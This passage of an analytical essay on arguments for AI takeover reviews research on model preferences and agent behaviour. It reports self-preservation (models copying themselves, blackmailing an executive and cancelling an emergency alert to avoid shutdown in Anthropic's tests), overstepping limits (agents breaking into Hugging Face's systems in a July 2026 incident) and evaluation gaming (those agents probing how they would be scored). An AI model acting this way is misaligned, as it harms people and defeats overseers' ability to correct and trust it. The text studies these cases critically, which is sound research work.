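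GPT-4o's answer shows that it can tell which plans people would find monstrous. The answer is much weaker evidence that the model would avoid such a plan if it had the power to carry one out. The superintelligence Dung describes, which writes excellent ethics papers, would have given the same answer, and so would a schemer. Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have no reason to say so.

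Still, understanding people matters a good deal if the system is trying to do what they mean. Russell's machine fails because it takes a request literally, and a machine that aims to carry out the request as its user intended wouldn't make that mistake. But if a system aims for a high score instead, a better understanding of people helps it work out what will impress whoever does the scoring.

Understanding what people value may also make it easier to train a system to care about it. Once a network has a detailed model of human values, training only has to make the network's choices depend on that model, without supplying the detail again. Hubinger compared systems of this kind to Martin Luther, who looked in the Bible to find out what God wanted. He used Christ, who has exactly God's own values, to stand for a system with the right values built in. He counted essentially one system of the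 Christ kind but several of the Luther kind, because a network's choices can be made to depend on its model in different ways. This weakens the idea that human values are too complex for training to find, although training can also make a system's choices depend on the wrong part of its model, such as what people will approve of instead of what is good for them.

### How consistent are models' preferences?

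In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what language models prefer. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated the questions with the options reversed, because a model may favour whichever comes first.

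To turn the answers into a utility function, they gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and assumed that its utility varies from one answer to the next along a bell curve. The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] ÷ √[σ(x)² + σ(y)²] )

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If x averages 1 and y averages 0, each with a spread of 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time. If these figures can predict a model's other choices, its preferences fit a utility function.

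The larger models gave more decisive answers, and utility functions fitted their answers better. They also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Tossing a coin for each of the three pairs would produce a circle a quarter of the time, but for the largest models the figure was below 1 per cent.

The experiment therefore gives some evidence that large models have stable preferences about states of the world, as P1 requires. But consistency doesn't show what the preferences are, or whether the models act on them. Mazeika and colleagues mostly recorded stated preferences, and a model gives up nothing by answering "A", so its answers may not match what it would do.

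They also report values that they find shocking, including cases in which a model values itself above humans. A powerful agent with that preference might sacrifice people to avoid shutdown, but P2 describes agents that are indifferent to people. A model that values its own existence at 10 and a person's at 1 still has a reason to keep the person alive when that doesn't threaten its own, while an indifferent model has none. To test P2, one would have to check whether a model gives people zero weight, and few of the preferences that shock readers involve zero weight.

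In another experiment, training a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly reduced its political bias, and the change carried over to questions that weren't part of the training. So developers can deliberately influence a model's stated preferences, which they couldn't do if training picked those preferences at random. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) has since applied the same method to models' views on education, a subject that matters little for P2.

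### How agents behave under pressure

Researchers have also put models in situations where a harmful action would help them. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, a 2025 paper by He and colleagues, tested language models for instrumental goals such as self-preservation. It reports cases in which a model told to make money tried to copy itself. The convergence thesis predicts this kind of behaviour, but making a copy doesn't take away anything that people need.

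Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) came closer to testing harm to people. It placed 16 models from several developers in simulated firms, where they could read and send email. In one test, the emails showed that an executive was about to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs. In a more extreme test, the executive was trapped in a room with too little oxygen, and most of the models cancelled the emergency alert that could have saved him in at least some runs.

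Anthropic designed these situations to leave the models few alternatives, and it had seen no such behaviour in real use. The models may also have suspected that the story was fictional. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of runs where it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 per cent where it stated that it was being tested. If those statements reflected what it took to be true, its usual refusal to endorse harm in conversation didn't reliably predict its actions.

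The tests show that a model can put its assignment or its own survival ahead of someone's life. They don't show that it gives the life no weight, because they offered no easy way to both spare the executive and keep the model running. A test of P2 would include such an option and vary how much the model had to give up to spare the person. A model that never gave anything up would fit P2, while one that accepted a small sacrifice but not a large one would be more like the agent with a slight concern for humans.

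A real incident in July 2026 went further than these simulations. While OpenAI was testing a group of its agents on a cybersecurity task, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and was not part of the task. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation would score them.

Nobody had asked the agents to harm the company, and the task didn't require it. The incident is a real example of a narrow goal that included nothing about outsiders and still led to harming them, as P3 predicts. It also shows that a harmful means can have surprisingly little to do with the assignment. But the agents took information and access, not anything that people need to live. An agent could care deeply about human life and still break into a computer, as some people do, so the attack is little evidence about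 whether P2 was true of these agents.

We can learn even less from it about the agents' final goals. An agent would have had a reason to study the scoring if it wanted a high score for its own sake, or if it wanted to complete the task and was unsure what counted as completing it. Or it might have had no lasting goal and just repeated a habit that had been rewarded in training. Investigators could rule out some of these explanations by telling new agents exactly how the scoring works. If those agents then left outsiders alone, the break-in was probably only a means to an end, but we still wouldn't know whether that end was the score or the task.
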